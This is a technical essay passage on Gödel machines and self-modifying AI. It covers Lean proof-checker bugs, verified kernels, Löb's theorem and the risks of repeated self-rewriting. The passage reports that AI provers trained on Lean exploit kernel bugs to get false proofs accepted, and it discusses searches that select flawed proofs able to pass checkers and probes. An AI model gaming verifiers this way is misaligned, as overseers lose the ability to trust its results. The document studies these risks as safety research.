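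Paulson is more dismissive of independent checkers. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. His claim about checkers may still be literally true, because people and AI models found the summer's bugs by studying the code, and nobody reports finding one because two checkers disagreed. But nanoda rejected most of the resulting false proofs, so anyone who had run it alongside the official kernel would have been protected from those.

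Requiring more checkers to agree can cause a machine to reject more valid proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that sonanoda, an experimental variant of nanoda, accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs in public tests. If five checkers each wrongly and independently rejected 2% of valid proofs, a machine that required all five to agree would lose nearly 10% of its provable improvements. In most cases this loss does little harm, because the machine keeps working with its old code.

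### Tests and verified checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many Lean checkers on the same collection of proofs. According to Breitner, it had 36 checkers by December 2026. After each of the summer's bugs, Lean's developers added tests based on the exploit, so anyone writing a new checker learns at once if they have repeated an old mistake. In the published results for the equality bug, two alternative checkers, rpylean and nyaya, still accept the false proof.

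Sonanoda rejected all 49 of the invalid proofs. Even if these were a random sample, a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of invalid proofs would have about an 8% chance of rejecting all 49. They are not a random sample, because they include the exploits people already know about, and a new exploit will differ from them.

A proof that the checker is correct would cover unknown exploits too. Carneiro's lean4lean was the first attempt at this for Lean. It combines a checker with a formal description of Lean's logic and a still unfinished proof that the checker implements that logic. At the time of the Collatz case, the proof didn't yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura says that Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to complete that part. This is plausible, since that part can't be proved while the checker lacks a necessary check.

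In October 2026, Lean began to include a kernel called con-leche. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) calls it the first kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory under which all of it holds. No interpretation makes False hold, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False as long as the set theory is consistent. The verified program checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

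The theorem is about con-leche's source code, so Lean's compiler or runtime library could still introduce an error, as the overflowing counter did in the official kernel. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions run on different compilers and libraries, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. This is a better use of a second checker than simply writing another one and hoping that its mistakes are different. Con-leche's proof rules out errors in the algorithm, and the comparison with con-ron guards against errors in what lies beneath it. (The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so some trust in that kernel remains.)

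HOL Light also has a verified version, Candle, which Paulson describes as the ultimate choice for anyone who cares mainly about soundness. Candle is built on CakeML, so its guarantee doesn't depend on an unverified compiler. Its logic is much simpler than Lean's, which makes the theorem about it easier to understand and check.

When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Lean users turned to con-leche to check it. The next difficulty is size. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, another project has more than 50 million, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says that external checkers, as currently run, cannot handle developments this large, and that Lean needs to recheck only what has changed. A machine that often rewrites itself would need the same, because its earlier theorems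 about itself are useful only while they still describe the running code.

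## Whether a system can prove its own proof checker sound

Con-leche and Candle each had a correctness proof before anyone relied on them. A Gödel machine may have to produce such a proof itself, because most of the software it could switch to will also accept rewrites based on proofs. Whether the switch is beneficial then depends partly on whether the conclusions of those later proofs are true.

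Schmidhuber's easy case, in which a subroutine becomes twice as fast, already raises this problem, because the subroutine belongs to the proof searcher. Suppose that 1,000 cycles remain and the machine earns 1 per cycle. At its present speed, the searcher will find one more rewrite after 400 cycles. With the faster subroutine, it will find the same rewrite after 200. (To keep the sums short, installation takes no time here.)

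| Later rewrite changes reward per cycle to | Total with old searcher | Total with faster searcher | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 400 + 600 × 1.2 = 1,120 | 200 + 800 × 1.2 = 1,160 | +40 |
| 0.8 | 400 + 600 × 0.8 = 880 | 200 + 800 × 0.8 = 840 | −40 |

The speed-up is beneficial only if the later rewrite is. The machine can't yet determine what that rewrite will be, only that the searcher will have proved a target theorem about it. Concluding from this that the rewrite will be beneficial requires the principle that whatever the machine's formal system proves about rewrites is true.

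It could instead work out exactly which rewrite the searcher will find, but that would take about as much work as running the searcher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, generalises this into the "Vingean principle". An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection. They think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but consider proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

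### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. "S ⊢ A" means S proves A. □A is the statement "S proves A" written in the language of S, using Gödel's coding of proofs as numbers. ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if S proves its own consistency, S is inconsistent:

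If S ⊢ ¬□⊥, then S ⊢ ⊥.

Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. If S proves "if S proves A, then A is true", S also proves A itself:

If S ⊢ □A → A, then S ⊢ A.

Gödel's theorem is the case where A is ⊥, because "□⊥ → ⊥" is another way of writing "¬□⊥". Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose that S proves □A → A.
2. Add ¬A to S as an axiom, and call the larger system S*.
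3. S* proves ¬□A, because □A would imply A, which contradicts the new axiom.
4. If S doesn't prove A, adding ¬A to S can't produce a contradiction. S* can carry out this argument too, so from ¬□A it proves that S* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, S* is therefore inconsistent.
6. Since adding ¬A to S leads to a contradiction, S proves A.

### The obstacle

The machine needs "□A → A" for every statement A of the form "rewrite R is beneficial", because the rewrite isn't known in advance. Suppose its system S proves all of these implications.

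1. S proves, for every rewrite R, that if S proves R beneficial, then R is beneficial.
2. Let R be a rewrite that erases all the software and earns nothing from then on. Step 1 applies to R as well.
3. By Löb's theorem, S proves that R is beneficial.
4. The machine installs R.

S can also prove that R earns nothing, so S is inconsistent. A consistent system can prove "if this system proves the rewrite beneficial, then it is beneficial" only for rewrites it already proves beneficial, so the principle adds nothing.

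Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if its decision process leads it to approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat. They found that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward formal version of such an agent.

*A simple model of the Loebstacle* reduces the problem to a sequence of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Ideally they would all continue. Each agent goes through pairs of an action and a utility, from the highest utility down, and takes the first action that Peano arithmetic proves to be worth at least that much. Suppose the next agent first considers whether exploding is worth some large amount, which it isn't. That agent will explode only if Peano arithmetic proves a falsehood. To show that continuing is safe, the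 present agent has to rule this out, which amounts to proving Peano arithmetic consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't justify continuing, even though continuing would be safe.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most popular axioms for reasoning about knowledge and belief face it once agents can reflect on themselves, and presents two sets of axioms that avoid it.

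Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers all later self-changes, so that all "meta-levels" collapse into one, seems to imply that a Gödel machine avoids this problem. The claim is true of any target theorem the machine proves, because utility covers the rest of the machine's life. But it doesn't explain how the machine could find the proof, and Löb's theorem rules out the most natural way. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows, in a model based on formal logic, that naive approaches can leave an agent unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites. These results suggest that a machine that keeps its proof searcher will prove far fewer rewrites beneficial than Schmidhuber's easy case suggests, though they don't refute Theorem 4.1 or show that no proof exists.

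The problem remains in practice even though a real computer has room for only finitely many proofs. The machine could in principle check in advance that the conclusion of each one is true, but this would take longer than the search it is supposed to justify. Löb's theorem also has a version for programs with limited memory and speed.

Missing a useful rewrite usually does little harm. The greater danger is that the machine's designers get impatient and add the axiom "whatever this system proves is true", where "this system" includes the new axiom. Steps 2 to 4 then apply, and the machine can install any rewrite.

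### A task put off forever

Weaker forms of self-trust may avoid the contradiction and still go wrong. Suppose a machine has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it presses the button unless it can prove that it will do so on a later day. Suppose also that its formal system accepts the conclusions of tomorrow's proofs as true. Today it can reason as follows:

1. Tomorrow I will either press the button or leave it.
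2. If I leave it, I will have proved that I press it on some later day.
3. What I prove tomorrow is true, so in either case I will press the button after today.

The system therefore leaves the button alone, and because the same reasoning is available every day, it never presses it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. No single day's observation refutes the false conclusion that the button will eventually be pressed, since there is always a later day. Like Peano arithmetic with the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the system can be consistent and still prove something false about what a program will eventually do.

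### Rewrites that need no self-trust

A machine avoids the obstacle if it switches to code that no longer accepts rewrites based on proofs, but it then never improves again. For example, if the new code will press a lever until the end of the machine's life, the target theorem concerns only lever-pressing and whatever the old searcher would have found.

Keeping the checker fixed is less drastic. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. It could accept an update on two conditions:

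- A proof shows that the update is safe until the next replacement.
- A simple comparison of the code shows that the update contains the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, or none at all.

Each proof then covers one version for a limited time and doesn't have to refer to later proofs. The designers still need to establish, but only once, that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions. The rest of the software, including the part that searches for proofs, can change freely.

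This works well for safety, because the file survives if every version leaves it alone until the next version takes over. It works less well for utility, because a target theorem compares totals over the rest of the machine's life. The designers could instead require each new version to earn at least 1 in every cycle until the next version replaces it. But that rule would reject the beneficial rewrite in the running example, because the machine earns nothing during installation.

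### Trusting a weaker system

S can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can. Call Peano arithmetic S₀. Let S₁ be S₀ plus a reflection principle, which consists of the axioms "if S₀ proves A, then A" for every statement A. Let S₂ be S₁ plus the same axioms about S₁, and so on. A machine that uses S₁₀ can prove that the conclusions of a successor using S₉ are true, and that successor can approve one that uses S₈.

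After ten such rewrites, the machine reaches S₀ and can no longer approve a successor in this way. A machine that starts with S₁₀₀₀ and rewrites itself once a day reaches S₀ in less than three years. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman extended the series to infinite levels, but a machine that starts at an infinite level still reaches S₀ after finitely many rewrites. Each successor has fewer axioms than the machine that approved it, so along the way the machine loses the ability to prove some useful rewrites beneficial.

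The proof assistant Nuprl has used the same idea. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, it has a rule for deriving A from "A is provable", and each use of the rule carries a level. The proof of A may use the rule only at lower levels, which prevents the circularity that Löb's theorem needs.

### Adding an assumption from outside

Another proposal is that an agent should believe its logic, L, is sound without trying to prove this in L. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that this removes the problem. The agent could then accept a proof in L from any source, and could leave finding proofs to subordinates with more computing power. A reply points out that L together with this belief is a new system, L′, which can prove that L is sound but not that L′ is. The agent can therefore usefully delegate to agents that use L, but it can't approve an agent that reasons exactly as it does. The proposal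 amounts to one step of the descending series.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented such a step in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). They placed a formal copy of HOL inside HOL. They then assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual methods of building sets. This assumption provides a model, a collection of sets in which the statements of the inner copy have a meaning. Their program proves "if the inner copy proves A, then A is true" in two stages:

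1. A theorem from earlier work says that everything the inner copy proves is true in the model.
2. The program goes through A piece by piece and proves that A means the same in the model as it does outside.

Most of the work went into the second stage, which took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. The program can handle almost any statement A, even a false one. If A is false, the result implies that the inner copy doesn't prove it. Löb's theorem doesn't turn this result into a proof of A, because the outer system has an assumption that the inner copy lacks.

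For the same reason, each repetition of the step requires another cardinal. A proof in the inner copy can't use the assumption about the cardinal, so a system that assumes one such cardinal can't prove the soundness of successors that also assume it. A system that assumes n + 1 nested cardinals can prove the soundness of proofs that assume n. The same limit applies to verified checkers such as Candle, whose soundness proofs require stronger assumptions than the logic they check.

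### Leaving the number of levels open

In a descending series, each machine commits to a particular level. Parametric polymorphism instead leaves the level as an unspecified number t. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a form of it that they call model polymorphism.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t nested large cardinals of the required kind. The machine accepts a new version v only with a proof of this statement:

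For every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

The requirement is the same for every version, so later versions don't have to use weaker systems. Suppose the designers assume L(3) and want to show that the initial version, v₀, is safe for three updates. They have already checked by ordinary means that v₀ is safe until its first update.

1. v₀ is safe for three updates if every version it accepts is safe for two.
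2. v₀ accepts a version v₁ only with a proof that L(2) implies Safe(2, v₁), among other cases. Since the designers assume one more cardinal than this proof does, they can conclude that v₁ really is safe for two updates.
3. The proof about v₁ can use the same argument one level down. It assumes L(2) and shows that every version v₁ accepts is safe for one update.

Each update uses up one level of trust and leaves one fewer update to make, so the number of levels and the number of remaining updates always fall at the same rate.

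To cover any number of updates, the designers must assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that assuming a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, would be enough, and that set theorists make this assumption fairly often. A designer who already accepts it has to assume little more. The guarantee covers failures that happen after some finite number of updates, such as overwriting the file. It doesn't ensure that a machine ever presses the button, because no finite number of updates shows that it never will. As of 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar had automated the proofs of the reflection principle but had not yet built a self-modifying system that used them.

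### Probabilities instead of certainty

The designers could also stop requiring certainty. Löb's theorem applies to a system that *proves* "if I prove A, then A", so it does not apply to a machine that only assigns this statement a probability of 99%.

Much less than 99% may be enough. In the example of the faster searcher, suppose the later rewrite has a probability p of ruining the machine, so that it gets no reward afterwards, and otherwise raises its reward to 1.2 per cycle. The faster searcher makes this rewrite 200 cycles sooner, so it loses 200 if the rewrite is ruinous and gains 40 if it is good. The speed-up has a positive expected value when 40 × (1 − p) > 200 × p, which means p is below one in six.

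Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

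A machine also needs a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does this by revising its probabilities as it computes for longer. It has a form of self-trust, in that if it learns it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it now gives that statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. But this self-trust holds only in the long run, with no guarantee by any particular date, and it covers beliefs, not decisions. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. A 2018 post in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* collection is titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

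The main drawback for a Gödel machine is a weaker guarantee. It would prove only that the switch is a good bet according to its own probabilities, which may be wrong.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

A working program already replaces its own proof checker after proving a theorem about the replacement. It is the theorem prover Milawa, which Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe in detail. Its kernel has 1,700 lines of code in the programming language Lisp. At first the kernel accepts only proofs that spell out every step in the basic rules of the logic. A command called switch tells it to use a different checker from then on, but only after the user has proved the "fidelity claim":

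If the new checker accepts x as a proof, then there is a proof p with the same conclusion that the original checker accepts.

For example, the second checker lets users go from "A or B" to "B or A" in a single step. The original rules need three lines:

1. A or B (given)
2. not-A or A (a basic rule)
3. B or A (from lines 1 and 2 by the "cut" rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C")

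Davis wrote a function that turns any use of the new step into these three lines, and proved that its output is always a valid proof under the original rules. The new checker never has to run this function, because it is enough to know that the longer proof exists.

The second checker adds 26 such rules. Each of the later checkers accepts bigger steps than the one before, and the eleventh can apply a whole sequence of automatic proof methods as one step. The proof of the fidelity claim for the second checker takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Later claims would have been too long to prove in the original rules, so Davis used the intermediate checkers to verify them. Davis and Myreen compare the cost of one proof at different levels:

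| Checker | Size of the proof (million Lisp pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too large to build with 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | Under 3 minutes |

This is a large improvement, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. If □ₙA means that the new checker accepts a proof of A, and □₁A means that the original one does, the fidelity claim is □ₙA → □₁A. This relates two kinds of provability and doesn't assert that A is true. If A is a contradiction, the claim means that the new checker can prove it only if the original could. Milawa can therefore replace its checker any number of times without moving to a weaker system.

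The drawback is that everything depends on the original rules. If they are sound, every later checker is sound too, but if they are inconsistent, they prove the fidelity claim for any checker. According to ACL2's *Milawa*, the first account of the system reduced trust in the prover to trust in the kernel, whose correctness it assumed at some level. Davis and Myreen later proved in HOL4, outside Milawa, that the logic is sound, that the kernel follows it, and that a specially written Lisp runtime executes the kernel correctly. The runtime consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code, started by a small unverified C program. By Gödel's theorem, Milawa could not have proved its own logic sound unless that logic was inconsistent.

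The fidelity claim is also about the new checker as a mathematical function, while the computer runs a Lisp program. To keep Milawa from proving one checker faithful and running another, the kernel creates the program from the same definition as the function and doesn't let users redefine it.

A Gödel machine could use the same method to speed up its checker, but a fidelity claim isn't a target theorem. For example, Milawa would accept a checker that rejects every proof, which Davis and Myreen call perfectly safe, though not useful. Fidelity also doesn't settle whether a faster search is beneficial. If the old system proves a false theorem about a later rewrite, a faithful but faster checker helps the machine make the same mistake sooner. The designers could let the machine replace its checker on a proof of fidelity alone, and rely on outside evidence that the original system is sound.

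Milawa's rule also excludes any checker that accepts more than the original rules can derive, such as one that adds a new, true axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that the new checker is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is true. This would let a machine move to stronger systems, but the proof would need the large-cardinal assumptions that Milawa's method avoids. They left open how the two methods compare in practice.

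## How the risk grows with repeated modification and proof search

A Gödel machine may rewrite itself thousands of times, and every rewrite depends on the same five conditions. A failure that is unlikely in any one rewrite can become likely over a long sequence. Proof search adds to the risk because the checker receives only the proofs that the search finds, and these may be far from typical.

### Adding up the chances of failure

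For a single rewrite, the chance that at least one premise fails is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

Mathematicians call this the union bound, and it holds however the failures are related. Suppose the designers estimate a 3% chance of failure for the world model, 2% for the utility function, 0.5% for the running program, 0.1% for the hardware and 0.01% for the checker. By these estimates, the chance that at least one fails is between 3%, the largest of the five, and 5.61%, their sum. A perfect checker would lower the upper bound only to 5.60%, while halving the risk in the world model would lower it to 4.11%.

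The chance that the rewrite is bad is no higher than this and may well be lower, because a rewrite can be beneficial even when a premise is false.

Now suppose that each acceptance has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad.

| Acceptances | Chance that all go well |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

For a 99% chance that 1,000 acceptances all go well, the error rate has to be about 0.001% each.

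These figures assume that errors occur independently, as random hardware faults do. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that one shared axiom is false, and that this would make every rewrite bad. The expected number of bad rewrites over 1,000 acceptances is still 1. But with independent errors, 63% of machines make at least one bad rewrite and hardly any make more than five, whereas with the shared axiom, 99.9% make none and the rest make 1,000. Running each check twice helps against independent errors but not against a false axiom.

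Most real cases probably lie in between. A false axiom may do no harm until a rewrite relies on it, as with the registers missing from CompCert's specification.

### Spending an error budget

If each rewrite has the same chance of introducing an error, however low, a machine that keeps rewriting itself forever will almost certainly make a bad change eventually. To avoid this, the error rate has to fall fast enough for its sum over all rewrites to stay finite. Wu and colleagues, who replace proofs with statistical tests, give the k-th test an error allowance of 0.05 / (k(k + 1)). The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances add up to 5% over an unlimited number of tests. By the union bound, the chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement is then at most 5%. The tests needn't be independent, but each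 one's error rate must be correct given everything that happened before it, and failed attempts use up allowances too.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted how finely it calculated integrals, over 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. When it relied on a quick test of eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. When every promising change also had to pass a confirmation test, no run accepted such a change, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. A constant 5% error allowance per test did just as well here. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the quick test made no errors, so the extra evaluations gained nothing.

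The shrinking allowance also makes small improvements hard to accept. In one calculation, a test with a 5% allowance detected a small improvement 29% of the time, but with the tenth test's allowance it detected the same improvement less than 5% of the time.

A gate that requires proof can use this method for errors that more checking reduces, such as hardware faults. But more computation doesn't make the world model more likely to be true at the thousandth rewrite than at the first, because that requires new evidence about the world.

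### What a search selects

A proof searcher stops at any proof the checker accepts, whether or not the proof depends on a false axiom, a loosely specified utility function or a bug in the checker. Here, an accepted proof is "flawed" if the rewrite it supports is bad, and "genuine" otherwise. If the search finds genuine proofs at rate g per candidate and flawed ones at rate f, the share of accepted proofs that are flawed is f / (f + g).

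| Genuine proofs | Flawed proofs | Bad acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million candidates | 1 per 10 million | 9% |
| 1 per 10 million | 1 per 10 million | 50% |
| 1 per 100 million | 1 per 10 million | 91% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows, but the supply of genuine improvements differs, and it will tend to shrink as the machine uses up the easy ones. Designers therefore need to estimate how often a premise fails among the proofs the searcher finds at that later stage, because a rate measured on early rewrites may be far too low for later ones.

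Training can also raise f. If a learning system receives a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof, a trick that exploits a bug becomes more common in its later attempts. A tenfold increase in flawed proofs would raise the 9% in the first row to 50%.

De Moura wrote in March 2026 that AI systems trained on Lean sometimes exploit bugs in its implementation. They need not be trying to cheat. Rute (2025) suggested that when a prover from the company DeepSeek exploited a Lean bug, the exploit may have looked like a legitimate step in the model's reasoning. Claude's seven proofs of False in Rocq came from a deliberate search, so they show that a search can reach such proofs but not how often one turns up by accident.

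*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes the comparator tool and experienced Lean users who discuss it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a subtly wrong theorem statement. Max argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on proof checking, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat.

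Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects models to cheat and find more bugs, but thinks people will catch them. Exploits tend to be brittle, and investigators could have exposed the false Collatz disproof by running its malformed declaration through Lean's front end. They can also export a suspicious proof as plain data and examine it without running any of the attacker's code.

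Thomas may well win, but the argument relies partly on people having time to be suspicious, whereas a Gödel machine switches as soon as check() succeeds. Its designers could automate some of these probes, although the search would then select for flawed proofs that pass both check() and the probes.

### When successors outgrow their axioms

An axiom that was true at first may not stay true. Suppose the designers checked the world model against the requests that the first program received. A faster successor attracts users in other countries, who ask for different things. Another successor buys new processors, which the hardware axioms don't describe. If the axioms were meant to cover the machine's whole life, they were false from the start, but nobody could have discovered this by testing the first program.

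In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) points out that most guarantees in machine learning assume the data and the evaluator are independent of the learner, but a self-modifying agent influences both. Sengupta adds that violating a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but doesn't make the conclusion false.

The drift may even die out. Suppose each adjustment to the machine changes its surroundings in a way that requires a further adjustment r times as large. If r is 0.5, the adjustments are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which never add up to more than 2. If r is 1.2, the tenth further adjustment is about six times the size of the original. Sengupta cites a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) that gives a threshold of this kind for models retrained on data they have influenced. But the proof would then need another axiom about the environment, that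 r is below 1, and a large gain in capability could make that axiom false.

A rewrite can also make later ones worse. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses a conflict identified by Wang and colleagues, in which changes that improve immediate performance undermine the statistical conditions for later learning. A target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, so it should account for this conflict, but only if the axioms correctly describe how the new code will learn.

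Moser and colleagues construct a sequence in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Take ten tasks and a benchmark that counts only those solved within a time limit. The first program solves all ten, too slowly to score. Each update makes one task fast and gives up another:

| Updates | Solved in time (benchmark score) | Solved late | Unsolved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
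| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that judges the benchmark perfectly accepts every step. If the benchmark is the utility function, a Gödel machine can prove that each step raises utility. But if utility is the total number of tasks solved, a sound system can't prove that any step is beneficial. Proofs have an advantage over tests here because they can cover a program's behavior beyond any time limit. For gates that rely on tests, Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

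### Limits on automatic gates

The impossibility theorem described earlier rules out an automatic gate that always reaches a decision and accepts every improvement and nothing else. Two natural ways around it fail. The first is to require the gate only to find some improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues show that a list can include a program that runs the search on that same list and behaves badly if the search selects it. The second is to let the gate toss coins and sometimes be wrong. If its chance of error is at most one in three on every input, a program could work through all possible coin tosses and take the more likely answer, which would give the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a program that defeats the gate, but such a program still exists.

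Both guarantees hold again if the score counts only what a program does within T steps and the gate evaluates a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run each proposal for T steps. A program that ran the gate inside itself would exceed T, because the gate takes longer than T steps to finish.

The impossibility theorem gives no reason to expect that a sound gate requiring proof will accept bad modifications. It implies only that the gate will miss some improvements, as already described. The bounded result is also of limited use to a Gödel machine, because the machine's utility covers its entire remaining lifetime, and simulating even one proposal for all the remaining cycles would use up those cycles.

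Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers safety instead of improvement and asks for two things at once. The chances of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, so that the total risk stays bounded. The chances of accepting a safe change must have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops changing. Write δ for the first chance at a given step and TPR (true positive rate) for the second. For a gate that classifies changes by their features, where safe and unsafe changes overlap, Scrivens shows that

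TPR ≤ C × δ^β

for constants C and β, with β below 1. If δ falls as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, the sum of the TPRs is finite too, and the system almost surely stops accepting changes. The proof assumes continuous parameters and, in its basic form, a mix of proposed changes that stays the same over time. Some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), escape it.

As a finite example, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. A threshold that lets through 1% of unsafe changes lets through about 9% of safe ones. Over a million steps, with a total risk allowance of 1, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 safe changes. A verifier that accepts half of the safe changes and no unsafe ones would accept 500,000.

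Scrivens's own verifier accepts a modification if it changes the parameters by less than a calculated distance. For example, suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least 10 cm from every obstacle in a list of scenarios, and changing the parameters by 1 unit moves the robot's path by at most 50 cm. Any change smaller than 0.2 units is then safe in those scenarios. But if the true maximum is 100 cm, a change of 0.15 units could move the path by 15 cm and cause a collision. In a test on the language model GPT-2, all 50 changes within the permitted distance were safe, but Scrivens had estimated the equivalent of the 50 cm limit from random samples, with a safety factor of five.

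The strict divide Scrivens draws here between classification and verification seems too strong. No change within the permitted distance is unsafe, so the overlap that the impossibility theorem assumes doesn't exist there, and a classifier that measured the same distance could apply the same rule. The advantage comes from knowing the 50 cm bound. A system can also accept infinitely many changes without leaving that small region, so an infinite sum doesn't mean unlimited improvement.

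The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to a sound proof gate, whose δ is zero as long as its premises are true. But if each modification has the same nonzero probability of introducing a new error, the sum of those probabilities is infinite, and the gate fails the first of Scrivens's two requirements.

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) examines what a better searcher can get past a fixed verifier. In the experiment, an agent repaired small logic programs by choosing AND, OR or XOR at each of seven points, which gave 2,187 possible targets. Trying candidates blindly took 1,094 verifier calls on average, while a search that learned from counterexamples took about 10. Both methods reached every target. When the agent was allowed to edit only four of the points, no search method could reach more than 81 targets.

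Lu's general theorem gives two conditions under which a successor can't get any new task accepted. The successor's checker must accept nothing that the old one would have rejected, and the records the successor normally submits must already have been permitted. The theorem applies directly to a gate that demands proof. With the same axioms, rules and limits on proof length, a more capable searcher finds theorems sooner but can't make new ones provable. A sound checker therefore stays sound however good the searcher becomes. If the checker has a bug, the flawed proofs were already possible, and a better searcher reaches them sooner. Changes to the axioms or the checker therefore deserve much closer review than changes to the searcher.

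### Reducing the risk over many rewrites

The obvious precaution is to recheck the assumptions before each switch. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends recording what each check relies on, so that a later change triggers a recheck of the assumptions it affects. Proof assistants can already list the axioms a theorem depends on. If a rewrite replaced the processors, the machine could look up every earlier proof that used axioms about the old hardware.

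The rechecks need fresh data, because keeping a test secret doesn't help if the machine can keep trying. In Lu's example, a hidden test contains one of 100 tasks, and each candidate solves a different one. The first candidate has a 1% chance of passing. If the first 50 fail, the next has a 2% chance, and if 99 fail, the last is certain to pass.

Requiring a minimum gain leaves room for small errors. In the running example, the new code runs for 950 cycles, so a required gain of 30 covers an overestimate of about 0.03 per cycle. A minimum gain can also limit the number of rewrites. If reward can't exceed 3 per cycle and every rewrite must raise the average by at least 0.01, a machine that starts at 1 can make at most 200 such improvements. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of error, the probability that all 200 are correct is 82%. If the machine accepts a 201st rewrite, at least one of the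 201 must have fallen short of the required gain.

The margin is hard to choose. Lu's rule for statistical tests adds an allowance for the difference between the test and real use. If a test always shows a gain from a harmful change, more testing only strengthens the false conclusion, and the test's own data can't show how large the allowance should be. Likewise, a Gödel machine can't determine from its axioms how wrong they are.

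Limiting the search helps most when improvements run out. If the machine always continues until it finds a proof, 9% of searches end in a bad acceptance in the first row of the selection table and 91% in the last. If it stops after a million candidates, those figures fall to 6% and 9%, but it finds a genuine proof in only 61% of searches in the first row and 1% in the last.

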